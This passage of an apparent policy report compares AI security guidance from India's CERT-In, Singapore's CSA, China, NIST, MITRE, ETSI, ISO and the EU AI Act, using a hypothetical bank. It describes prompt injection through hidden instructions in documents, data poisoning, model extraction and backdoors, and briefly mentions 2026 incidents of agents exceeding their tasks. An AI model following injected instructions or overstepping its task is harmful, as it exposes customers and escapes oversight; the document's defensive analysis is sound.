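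CERT-In's wording fits the narrower reading better. The phrase "covered under the relevant provisions" implies that some organisations are not covered, and CERT-In (2025) lists helping organisations prepare for audits as one of the text's two purposes. If this reading is right, a start-up that sells a chatbot to shops might never need an auditor, and the November guidelines would have no more force for it than the allied guides do.

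Other regulators could close this gap. CERT-In names the banking, securities, insurance and telecommunications regulators as intended users of the guidelines, but sets no separate rules for their sectors. Bhattacharjee suggests that each regulator make the guidelines binding on the companies it supervises. He considers government purchasing the easiest method, since ministries could refuse to buy AI rated moderate or above without an audit certificate. The start-up would then need a certificate to sell such a system to a ministry.

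### Systems that never meet an auditor

The low tier is the weakest point in the design because the organisation rates its own system first. An auditor can correct a rating, but may never see a system that the organisation has rated low.

Suppose the bank's complaints department rates its summarising tool as low-risk because it only writes summaries for staff. The tool also has a password that opens the whole customer database, which would probably put it in a higher tier. The department's own review misses this because the reviewer didn't set up the password and doesn't know what it opens. An outside auditor would have found the problem in an afternoon, but nobody hires one because the rating is low.

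The bank has little to gain from looking more closely, because a higher rating brings yearly fees, more paperwork and possibly a bad report. Even an honest manager will tend to choose the lower of two plausible scores.

The bank's audit of its riskier systems offers some protection. An auditor examining the assistant could ask for a list of all the bank's AI systems and question the ratings that look too low. But the auditor can only question systems on the list, and staff often use AI tools their employer doesn't know about. In a 2026 study cited by Bhattacharjee, IBM found that such "shadow AI" added 17.9 million rupees to the cost of the average Indian breach in which it was present.

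Bhattacharjee proposes that CERT-In publish examples for each sector and randomly check systems with low ratings. The examples would help organisations that are unsure how to rate their systems, but would not stop those that want to avoid an audit. Random checks would do more to deter them. If CERT-In checked one in 50 low-rated systems each year, a company with 20 such systems would have about a one in three chance of being checked that year, which might be enough to make its managers review their scores.

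### Too few auditors, of unknown skill

The government counted 237 approved auditing firms in March 2026, up from 200 in July 2025. CERT-In has not said how many of them are competent to audit AI. Most of these firms have so far sold network security testing, and a firm that does this well may never have tested a language model for prompt injection.

How much this matters depends on the demand for audits, and nobody has published a figure for that. If 10,000 organisations in India each had one system in the moderate tier or above, the 237 firms would each have to do about 42 AI audits a year on top of their ordinary work. If only one firm in five were competent, each of those would have to do more than 200. An auditor with that workload would be tempted to check documents and skip the tests.

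For ordinary audits, the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) already advises its members to find out how many other members an auditing firm serves, and how large its team is, before hiring it. It would be worth asking the same questions before an AI audit, and also asking to see the firm's past tests of language models.

Bhattacharjee suggests letting small firms rely on an audit of the vendor, so that a thousand users of one chatbot don't each have to commission their own. This would save a lot of repeated work on matters that are the same for every customer, such as how the vendor protects the model's weights, but it would not cover what each customer does with the model. The Legal 500 says a vendor's report can count as evidence, but warns that the business still has to understand the risks of its own deployment. For example, an audit of the bank's vendor could establish how often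 the model follows injected instructions, but not that the bank had given the model a password to 200,000 accounts.

### Six hours to report, 180 days of logs

Companies must meet the six-hour reporting deadline and keep logs for 180 days, because CERT-In's 2022 directions require both. Under the new guidelines, auditors check that companies comply. The clocks of all AI components must also agree so that investigators can put events in order. If the assistant's clock were four minutes ahead of the database's, the assistant's request for a record could seem to come after the database had delivered the record.

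Aryan wrote in November that companies must report all AI-related security incidents. The Indian Express and Bhattacharjee say companies must report only "reportable" ones. This fits the 2022 directions better, because they cover specified categories of incident. The bank would probably have to report that someone had tampered with the model, but probably not that the assistant gave a customer the wrong opening hours.

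Many cases will fall between an ordinary error and an attack. Suppose a hidden instruction in a payslip makes the assistant give one customer a fraudster's telephone number, without anyone breaking into a system. The bank would have six hours to decide how to classify it. Bhattacharjee asks CERT-In to publish examples of what counts. Without them, cautious companies will report too much and others too little.

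Compliance with the 2022 rule seems to have been poor at first. In early 2023, less than a year after it took effect, replies to requests under India's right-to-information law showed that only 15 organisations had reported incidents within the deadline. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many organisations had an incident they should have reported. CERT-In said it had no data on overall compliance.

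Outsiders can't easily check whether things have improved, because the government exempted CERT-In from the right-to-information law in November 2023. Keeping individual reports secret makes sense, since a company might not report a break-in if its competitors could read about it. That reasoning doesn't apply to yearly totals, and Bhattacharjee wants CERT-In to publish anonymised figures.

### A deadline that starts when someone notices

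Full compliance would still leave a large gap, because the six hours start only when the organisation notices the incident. The Indian organisations in the October advisory had not noticed the AI agents in their systems, so the six hours had never started. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

An organisation can also meet both duties and still be unable to investigate a breach fully. Suppose an intruder uses the assistant's key on 3 March to copy customer records, and the bank discovers this on 20 September. The bank reports the incident within an hour. It has kept 180 days of logs, so the oldest are from 24 March. It has obeyed both rules but can no longer tell which customers' records the intruder copied.

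The deadline may discourage monitoring. A bank with good alarms will have more incidents to report than a bank without them, and each one brings a six-hour rush and possibly awkward questions from CERT-In. Bhattacharjee concludes that audits must test detection first. Auditors can do this under the November guidelines, since monitoring is one of the nine domains. An auditor could repeat the bank's own test with a real key and dummy records. A bank that took four months to notice would fail, even if it had never broken the reporting rule.

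### What it costs to ignore CERT-In

The maximum fine for not complying with CERT-In rose to 10 million rupees in 2023. The average breach in India now costs 255 million rupees, about 25 times as much, so the fine is unlikely to motivate a company that isn't already worried about a breach.

Bhattacharjee argues that security still pays for itself, because red-team exercises and penetration tests reduce the cost of a breach by 24.7 million rupees. Whether it does depends on how likely a breach is. If the bank expects one every ten years, the tests save it an average of about 2.5 million rupees a year, and that saving alone justifies them only if they cost less. The 24.7 million figure may also overstate the tests' effect, since companies that pay for red teams probably take more care in other ways too. But it leaves out breaches that the tests prevent altogether and losses that fall on customers.

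Companies often decide not to pay for security audits. In 2023, 47% of the companies in the Nifty 100, an index of large Indian companies, did not carry out regular security audits or training. Bhattacharjee explains that an audit always costs money, while a breach may never happen, that customers bear part of the damage from a breach, and that a company that discloses a problem invites scrutiny.

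From May 2027, India's data protection rules allow penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for security failures, 250 times CERT-In's maximum. Bhattacharjee suggests that the Data Protection Board treat a current audit and a prompt report as reasons for a lower penalty. That would give companies an incentive to rate their assistants honestly, pay for audits and report incidents promptly.

This would help most with systems that handle personal data. A rival could copy the bank's fraud classifier through its query interface without exposing any customer's details, and the data protection penalties would then probably not apply. Bhattacharjee's main proposal is that CERT-In issue formal directions for high-risk and critical systems, as it did in 2022 for reporting and logs. Those directions would matter more for attacks of this kind.

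## Singapore's guidelines and China's framework

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) leaves a bank to decide whether its own controls are good enough, whereas in India an outside auditor may decide. China's national response team, CNCERT/CC, led work on a framework that covers much more than security, including harmful content and AI that escapes human control.

### Fourteen guidelines in five stages

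The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) are voluntary advice for "system owners", the organisations that adopt AI or are considering it. The guidelines cover only cybersecurity risks to AI systems, not fairness, transparency, AI safety, or criminals' use of AI to write malware or make deepfakes.

| Stage | What CSA asks of system owners |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Train everyone from developers to senior leaders in the security risks; assess those risks |
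| Development | Check suppliers and components; consider security when choosing a model; track and protect models, data, prompts and logs; secure the development environment |
| Deployment | Secure the infrastructure; plan for incidents; release the system only after security checks |
| Operations and maintenance | Monitor inputs, outputs and behaviour; manage the risks of updates; give users a way to report problems |
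| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

The allied guidelines of November 2023 have no separate stage for disposal. This omission matters if a bank deletes its old customer chats but leaves a model trained on them on a forgotten backup server. Anyone who finds the model can try to extract the chats from it, and no query limit would slow them down because they would have their own copy.

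CSA's advice on choosing a model is also useful, because different models are vulnerable to different attacks. Suppose the bank wants to sort incoming e-mails by department. A language model could do this without much preparation, but it might follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail. A small classifier that only picks one of ten departments cannot follow instructions, though a scammer could still mislead it, and a rival could copy it with far fewer queries than it would need to copy the language model. For this task the classifier is probably the better choice, since a copy would be worth little.

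On monitoring, CSA notes that outside providers may not log a customer's prompts, for privacy reasons, so the system owner may want to log them. A bank that rents its model and assumes the vendor keeps logs could find after an attack that no logs exist. The bank's own logs would contain account numbers and complaints, which is a good reason to protect them as carefully as the customer database.

### From a risk assessment to a control

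CSA recommends four steps for choosing controls. The organisation assesses the security risks to its AI system, ranks them by risk level, impact and available resources, and picks controls for those it wants to address. It then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it or do more. CSA advises organisations to consider repeating the process more often than for conventional software, because an AI system learns its behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules.

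CSA doesn't impose a scale for the first step, and the organisation can use its existing risk framework. The bank might score likelihood and impact from one to five and multiply them. The scores below are invented.

| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Control | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An e-mail with hidden instructions makes the assistant send out customer records | 4 × 5 = 20 | No access to accounts while the assistant handles outside e-mail | 4 × 1 = 4 |
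| A fraud ring plants a false hotline number in the chats used for training | 3 × 4 = 12 | Remove every telephone number that is not on the bank's own list | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| A scammer rewords a message until the fraud classifier lets it through | 5 × 2 = 10 | Flag senders who try many versions of a message | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| A lender that rents the classifier copies it | 2 × 3 = 6 | None, because lenders pay for exact probabilities | 6 |

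The first control reduces the impact of an attack, and the second makes the attack less likely to work. Once both are in place, the reworded messages, which ranked third at the start, are the largest remaining risk. The bank might have missed this if it had stopped after choosing its controls. The bank also knowingly accepts the risk that a lender could copy the classifier.

The weakness of this method is that the bank assesses itself. Unlike CERT-In's scores, CSA's fourth step takes safeguards into account, so the bank may count a filter that doesn't work. It can reduce this danger by using results from the security checks that CSA recommends before release. For example, a test in which the assistant followed 40 of 500 injected instructions would be a better basis for the bank's score than the vendor's claims about the filter.

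### What CSA offers against each attack

CSA left prescriptive controls out of the guidelines because AI systems differ so much. It put practical measures in a separate Companion Guide, which it wrote with AI and security practitioners. *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA's page for the two documents, describes the guide as a community-driven collection of controls from industry and academia. It refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, and to lists of the ten most important risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The Companion Guide is voluntary too, and CSA plans to keep updating both documents.

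The guidelines do not assign a control to each attack, but the bank can work out which ones are relevant:

| Attack | Closest guidelines | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Check the supply chain; secure the development environment; manage the risks of updates | How to find bad examples that arrive through normal channels |
| Evasion | Consider security when choosing a model; monitor inputs and behaviour | How to recognise an altered input |
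| Privacy inference | Consider how sensitive the training data is; monitor inputs; dispose of models securely | How much detail the model's answers should contain |
| Model extraction | Track and protect models; monitor inputs | How many queries to allow, and how precise the answers should be |

CSA lists poisoning as a risk of an insecure development environment and recommends access controls, logs and separate environments. Like the access controls in the allied guide of 2025, these do not stop a fraud ring from poisoning the data through the chat window. CSA's guideline on updates is more relevant because it warns that a change in the data can change a model's behaviour, which gives the bank reason to test each retrained version before release.

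For the supply chain, CSA suggests software bills of materials, code checks and vulnerability databases. Like an AIBOM, these do not detect poisoned models.

CSA's terms can also confuse a reader looking for a particular defence. Its glossary defines an extraction attack as copying a model through its outputs, but the main text groups inference and extraction together as ways to expose sensitive data or steal the model. A bank worried that its assistant might repeat old customer chats should therefore check the measures under both names.

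### The addendum on AI agents

CSA later added advice on agents in an addendum. It consulted the public on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and published the final text on 17 June 2026, according to its page *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). The page's subtitle still labels the release "for public consultation", so readers could mistake the text for a draft. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the addendum as finalised and its controls as voluntary.

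The Five Eyes agencies organise their guide to agents around five groups of risk. CSA instead advises system owners to map an agent's workflow and look for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. It illustrates the addendum with systems at different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, fraud detection and automated client onboarding.

Onboarding suits this method well because it has a clear sequence of steps. Suppose the bank uses an agent to open accounts for new customers. A map of its work could look like this:

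| Step | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant uploads a passport and a payslip | The payslip contains hidden instructions | Treat both documents as untrusted |
| The agent reads the name, date of birth and income | It copies a false name or follows the instructions | Use a model without tools for the reading, and have a program compare the name with the passport's machine-readable lines |
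| The agent checks the name against a sanctions list | It searches for a different spelling or skips the check | Have an ordinary program run the search |
| The agent rates the customer's risk | The instructions persuade it to choose "low" | Calculate the rating from fixed rules |
| The agent opens the account | It opens one for somebody who failed the check | Make the account system refuse unless the sanctions service has confirmed the result directly |

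The last control is the most valuable one against a customer on the sanctions list. Even if the hidden instructions manipulate the agent at every earlier step, the account system doesn't rely on what the agent reports. The bank might have missed this control if it had only asked how to make the agent resist injection. But the control doesn't detect a forged passport in somebody else's name, so the bank still has to verify the applicant's identity.

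A map like this is less reliable for an agent that plans its own route. If the onboarding agent can search the web, write programs and call other agents, the bank cannot list every route in advance. It can still list the actions that could cause serious harm, such as opening an account or changing a credit limit, and require a check before each one. That list is much shorter than a list of routes, and it stays the same when the agent finds a new route.

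### CNCERT/CC and the Chinese framework

China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. CNCERT/CC, the national response team, led the work with research institutes, companies and specialist AI organisations, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. CNCERT/CC therefore had a larger role than a response team that only signs another agency's guide.

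The framework's title is hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking agencies usually treat as separate subjects. The official English title uses "safety", but the framework also covers attacks on AI systems. An English reader who searched only for documents on AI security might overlook it.

CNCERT/CC and its partners divide the risks into three classes. The examples in the table apply them to the bank.

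| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks inherent in the technology | Weaknesses in models, data and systems, including attacks on them | A fraud ring poisons the chats used for training |
| Risks from using the technology | Harm to networks, harmful content, misuse in the physical world and manipulation of people's views | Someone uses the assistant to write a false rumour that the bank is about to fail |
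| Risks that follow from its use | Wider effects on society, the environment and ethics | Automation puts many of the bank's employees out of work |

China's framework pairs the risks it identifies with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures, and adds separate advice for groups such as developers, service providers and users. Organising the advice by risk helps readers who start with a problem, and might suit a regulator deciding which dangers need new rules. CSA's guidelines make it easier to find out what to do at a given stage of a project, so a bank about to retrain its assistant would probably find them more convenient.

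### Where content control and security differ

The Chinese framework is so broad that readers can easily confuse measures against harmful content with measures against attacks. A content filter checks text for prohibited material, but an attack can consist entirely of acceptable text. "Our hotline has a new number" would pass such a filter even if the number belonged to a fraud ring. Nor would a filter for political or violent content stop an AI assistant from e-mailing 200,000 customer records to a stranger. A company could therefore spend heavily on content control and remain vulnerable to poisoning and prompt injection.

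Loss of control has more in common with security. Preventing it is a guiding principle of version 2.0 of China's framework. The principle is relevant even to a bank's daily work because a milder form of the problem already occurs, as in the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks. Narrow permissions and reversible actions limit the damage whether or not an attacker is involved.

CSA's narrower scope is a disadvantage here, because the guidelines exclude AI safety and a system owner who reads them strictly might plan only for attackers. Some of the advice still helps. CSA tells owners to watch for problems "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise" and to give users a way to report concerns. But outsiders should be able to report concerns too, since the gym whose bookings an agent altered was not a user of that agent.

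### Technical detail and legal background

Singapore's guidelines contain 14 short recommendations, and CSA intended the Companion Guide to supply the methods, so a fair assessment of Singapore's technical detail has to include both documents. The Chinese framework covers a much wider subject and gives less space to each attack. For a bank that wants to secure one assistant, the two Singaporean documents and the addendum are a more practical starting point than the Chinese framework, which is more useful for checking whether the bank has overlooked an entire kind of risk.

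Neither country's guidance binds the bank by itself, but some related laws do. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services, to conduct regular risk assessments and audits. If the bank's assistant were part of such a system, the law could require an assessment that CSA's guidelines only recommend. An online shop with the same assistant would probably have no such duty.

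China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, impose binding duties on content on companies that offer such services to the public. A company that ignored the framework's advice on harmful content might therefore break the law, while ignoring its advice on model extraction would probably harm mainly the company itself.

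## National guidance compared with international frameworks

A vendor that sells the bank's language model in India, Singapore, Australia and Germany has four countries' security advice to read. International frameworks could replace some of that reading, or at least make the national documents easier to compare. Those from NIST and the US non-profit MITRE classify attacks, those from the European standards body ETSI set requirements, companies can be certified to ISO standards, and the EU AI Act is law.

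### Names and numbers for attacks

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, covers attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. NIST released the final version on 24 March 2025, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The taxonomy draws on more than 400 publications and gives each attack an identifier. It sorts attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's goal, such as degrading the system or learning private data.

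MITRE ATLAS, the attack database that Singapore's CSA recommends, is more useful to a security team. It separates attackers' goals from their methods and links many of the methods to documented cases. OWASP's top ten for language-model applications is meant for developers. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that it offers little on attackers' techniques and concentrates on language models. It would therefore help the bank with its assistant but not much with its fraud classifier.

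Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their own catalogue to both sets of identifiers. The table gives some of the matches.

| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013, plus four more for special kinds | AML.T0020 |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | AML.T0024.002 |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | AML.T0024.000 |
| Extraction of training data | NISTAML.038 | AML.T0057 |
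| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | AML.T0015 |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018, or NISTAML.015 if the instructions are hidden in outside content | AML.T0051 |

National guides use different names for the same attacks. Suppose three response teams each record a case in which a rival copied a company's model by querying it. One team files its case under "model stealing", another under "model extraction" and the third under "reconstruction". A search for any one of these terms would miss two of the three cases. If each team added the MITRE ATLAS identifier AML.T0024.002 to its report, one search would find them all.

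Identifiers don't remove all the ambiguity. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, NIST's entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attack in terms of different objectives. If a hidden instruction in a payslip makes the assistant give out a false hotline number, two analysts could correctly file the incident under different identifiers. Neither NIST nor ATLAS has an entry for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to make it misbehave.

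ETSI has planned a common reporting format and a scoring system for AI incidents, according to slides by the chair of its AI security committee (Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*). These could help national teams more than the attack identifiers do, because a team receiving a report also needs to know how serious the incident was.

### NIST's work on controls

The taxonomy helps the bank name an attack but doesn't specify which controls to put in place. NIST's best-known guidance on managing AI risk, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, covers security as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Colorado's original AI law gave companies that followed the framework a possible legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

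Two newer NIST projects deal with cybersecurity directly. One of them, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. One of the profile's three focus areas, "Secure", covers the risks an organisation takes on when it adds an AI system to its own environment (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). The profile also covers the use of AI for cyber defence, so only part of it is comparable with the national guides on securing AI.

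NIST's control overlays are more specific. They build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for ordinary computer systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. For example, the catalogue already contains a control on least privilege, and an overlay for agents could explain that this covers the tools an agent may use. According to ExecutiveGov, the planned use cases include generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. The bank could use the predictive AI overlay for its fraud classifier and the single-agent overlay for its assistant.

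Progress was slow at first. NIST had hoped to publish a draft of the first overlay early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it was still circulating an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI (NIST, 2026). Organisations will also be free to use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

### From a British code to a European standard

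ETSI is one of three European standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including generative ones. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI that the British government published in early 2025, and on the allied guidelines of November 2023.

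The European standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes sense only in the British original. ETSI also lists the November 2023 guidelines as a reference for seven of the standard's 13 principles, and cites German and Australian publications for several.

ETSI published an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025. It adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), and announced it on 14 January 2026. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia's did so in January. The deadline applies only to standards bodies, and companies don't have to follow the standard unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

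The 13 principles contain 72 provisions, spread over five phases from design to disposal. The choice of verb matters, because "shall" marks a requirement in an ETSI standard and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 contain only a "should". For example, ETSI (2025) treats the following as requirements:

- Developers release cryptographic hashes of any model components they give to others.
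- Developers who train on public data document where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it.
- Developers who offer an API to outsiders apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on the rate of access.
- Operators and developers give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess the risk of those permissions.
- Operators log what the system and its users do.

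ETSI only recommends that operators analyse those logs for signs of poisoning or intrusion, so the bank could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading them. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and checking whether a customer could reverse engineer a model from its outputs.

The standard goes further than most national guides in covering people outside the organisation that runs the AI. Developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which would give a business like the Australian gym somewhere to write. They should also support "affected entities" during and after an incident. But, probably because of a drafting mistake, the definition of that term covers only those "not directly affected" by an AI system, which would exclude the customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

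### What a certificate proves

The most widely used certificates cover an organisation's management rather than its models. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does the same for managing AI. An auditor who certifies an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that it has a process for assessing the risks of its AI systems, but doesn't have to measure how often its AI assistants follow injected instructions.

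*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises the AI management standard for lacking a mature set of controls matched to specific attacks. ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to help fill this gap with guidance on threats to AI systems. It was still under development when Pötsch (2024) compared the available standards in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*. Because ISO/IEC 27090 only offers guidance, a company would still seek certification under one of the two management standards.

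Pötsch proposed that Germany's BSI extend its detailed security catalogue, the Grundschutz, to cover AI. The BSI already certifies organisations against the catalogue. Pötsch compared it with the good practices for AI published by the European agency ENISA and found that it already covered most of the infrastructure. Four new modules, on governance, data, models and platforms, would be enough for the rest. A bank with a Grundschutz certificate could then add AI to its existing audit instead of starting a separate one.

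ETSI takes a more direct approach with a companion specification, TS 104 216, which explains how to evaluate an AI system against the 72 provisions. In January 2026, it also published a method for continuous, automated assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change (ETSI, 2026). This addresses a weakness of India's yearly audits, which can miss most versions of a frequently retrained model. After each retraining, an automated check could confirm that the new model's hash and the list of its data sources are on file. Judging whether the new transcripts contain a fraud ring's chats would be much harder to automate.

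### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these frameworks that can lead to a fine by itself. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't specify the measures.

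The article doesn't yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 15 may also cover less of the bank's AI than its managers would expect. The Act treats a system that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would not apply to the fraud classifier. It probably would not apply to an assistant that answers questions about balances either, but it would if the bank let the assistant decide who gets a loan. These categories reflect the harm that a system might do to people's rights and safety, so the assistant with a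 password to 200,000 accounts could be a serious security risk without being legally high-risk. CERT-In's tiers reflect this security risk better, because privileged access to live systems raises a system's tier.

Lawyers also disagree about what the article requires. Pötsch cites one analysis that found it unclear whether parts of the article require organisational measures, such as staff training and incident plans. Another analysis, for the European Commission's research centre, concluded that providers need both organisational and technical measures. Much of the national guidance consists of organisational measures, so the answer will affect how far a company can comply with the law by following the guidance.

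Technical standards are supposed to settle such details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally approved for this purpose, is presumed to meet the parts of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. The EU asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the Act, so following EN 304 223, which comes from a different standards body, ETSI, doesn't automatically give a company that presumption. In the meantime, national authorities have issued advice. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, for example, published its *Conformity assessment guideline* as non-binding help until harmonised standards were ready.

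### Which attacks the documents cover

NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS list most of the attacks below but set no requirements, so the table compares only documents that recommend or require action by organisations. "Named" means the text mentions the attack, or a class that includes it, without giving a specific measure against it. "Control" means the text gives such a measure. "Testable" means the text also states the measure as an obligation that an outsider could check. The second column shows the strongest treatment of each attack in any national document.

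| Attack | National guidance | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Control: hashes, provenance and filters (*AI Data Security*, 2025) | Testable: a record of the origin of public training data | Named |
| Model extraction | Control: protection of the query interface (allied guidelines, 2023) | Control: protection of the API | Named, as an attack on confidentiality |
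| Weight theft | Control: a vault and access by two people (*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024) | Control: "proportionate" protection | Named, as an attack on confidentiality |
| Evasion | Named (*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) | Named, as an adversarial attack | Named |
| Privacy inference | Control: masking and added noise (*AI Data Security*, 2025) | Control: threat modelling and checks on outputs | Named, as an attack on confidentiality |
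| Prompt injection | Control: filters, limited access and human approval (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026) | Named, in the introduction only | Absent by name |
| Supply chain | Testable: 19 elements of an AIBOM (CERT-In, 2025) | Testable: hashes of model components | Named, for pre-trained components |
| Agent privilege | Control: short-lived credentials and limited access (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026) | Testable: a risk assessment of the system's permissions | Absent |

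Guidance can be testable without being legally binding. CERT-In only recommends AIBOMs, and ETSI's requirements apply only to those who choose or have to follow the standard. But testable guidance is easier to audit. If a developer claims to meet ETSI's standard, an auditor can check whether the developer has a record of where its public training data came from. If the guidance only advises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor and the developer could disagree about what counts as appropriate.

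A testable requirement can still be weak. A developer could record the address and date of every web page it trained on, as ETSI recommends, and still train on 250 poisoned pages. ETSI itself expects poisoned data to be discovered after training, if at all. The record only helps the developer check later whether a page reported as poisoned was in its dataset.

ETSI is more concrete about model extraction than the three allied guides of 2023 and 2024 because it gives a limit on the rate of access as an example. But it sets no number and has no provision for comparing the limit with the size of the model. An auditor could therefore accept a limit far too high to protect the bank's fraud classifier.

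Evasion has the weakest coverage. ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but doesn't specify a method. No known defence stops every altered input, so nobody could comply with a literal reading. It would be more useful to require testing the fraud classifier against, say, 1,000 reworded scam messages before each release and publishing the share that got through. The bank could then compare each new version with the last, and other banks could compare products.

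Prompt injection is the clearest case in which national guidance is ahead of international frameworks. The introduction to ETSI's standard cites indirect prompt injection as a reason the standard is needed, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The standard's requirement to limit permissions would still contain much of the damage. The Five Eyes guide to agents has the rest of the advice the bank needs, such as when to ask for a person's approval.

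### Protecting weights from a state

The most serious threat to developers of the most advanced models may be a foreign intelligence service. ETSI requires "proportionate" protection for confidential weights and leaves the developer to decide what is proportionate. NSA's 2024 guide is more specific but gives the same advice for every model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes a finer scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacker that the developer should be able to stop. The first level covers amateurs, the second professional criminals, the third organised crime and insiders, the fourth routine operations by capable states, and the fifth top-priority operations by the most capable states.

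Such a scale makes it easier to discuss what "proportionate" means. The bank's fraud classifier needs only a low level, since an intelligence service could get its 101 numbers with 101 queries and is unlikely to break into the bank for them. The vendor of the bank's language model should aim for a higher level. A developer whose model could help to build weapons might need the highest level, and a government could ask the developer which level it had reached and who had checked.

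RAND's security levels concern theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has defined equivalent levels for integrity, which means protection from secret changes to a model. A developer can't simply reuse RAND's levels, because the attacks take different routes. A thief has to extract the weights from the developer's systems, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may only need to put poisoned text on the web. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical advice on integrity.

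Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Two of the top ten priorities concern hardware that protects model weights. One is confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of a chip and would close the gap in NSA's advice on encrypted storage. The other is a tamper-resistant module built specifically to hold weights.

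Their top priority, however, was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Their second was better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can hold off a determined state alone, and they want governments to share classified intelligence with AI developers. A public guide can't contain that intelligence, but national response teams, especially those inside intelligence agencies, are well placed to pass it on privately.

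Three of the paper's co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, so they have a financial interest in the paper's recommendations for more standards, audits and specifications for red-team tests. They disclose this interest in detail, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The interest is a reason for caution about the exact ranking, but it is less of a concern for the point about state attackers, which Irregular would gain little from inventing.

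### How researchers measure the gaps

Studies of gaps in AI security frameworks can look more objective than they are. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, rated existing frameworks on seven dimensions, with "yes", "partial" or "no" for each. If a "yes" counts as one point and a "partial" as half a point, which is a scoring that Cisco itself doesn't use, the results are as follows:

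| Framework | Score on all seven dimensions | Score without content safety and "unified integration" |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| OWASP | 2.5 of 7 (36%) | 2.5 of 5 (50%) |
| NIST's taxonomy | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Cisco's own framework | 7 of 7 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The choice of dimensions largely determines the outcome. Content safety concerns harmful text and images, which MITRE did not design ATLAS to cover, and "unified integration" favors frameworks that combine security with content safety, as Cisco's does. Without these two dimensions, ATLAS's score rises from 29% to 40%. The individual ratings are also debatable. For example, Chang and colleagues give NIST's taxonomy only a "partial" for AI security, although that is its entire subject.

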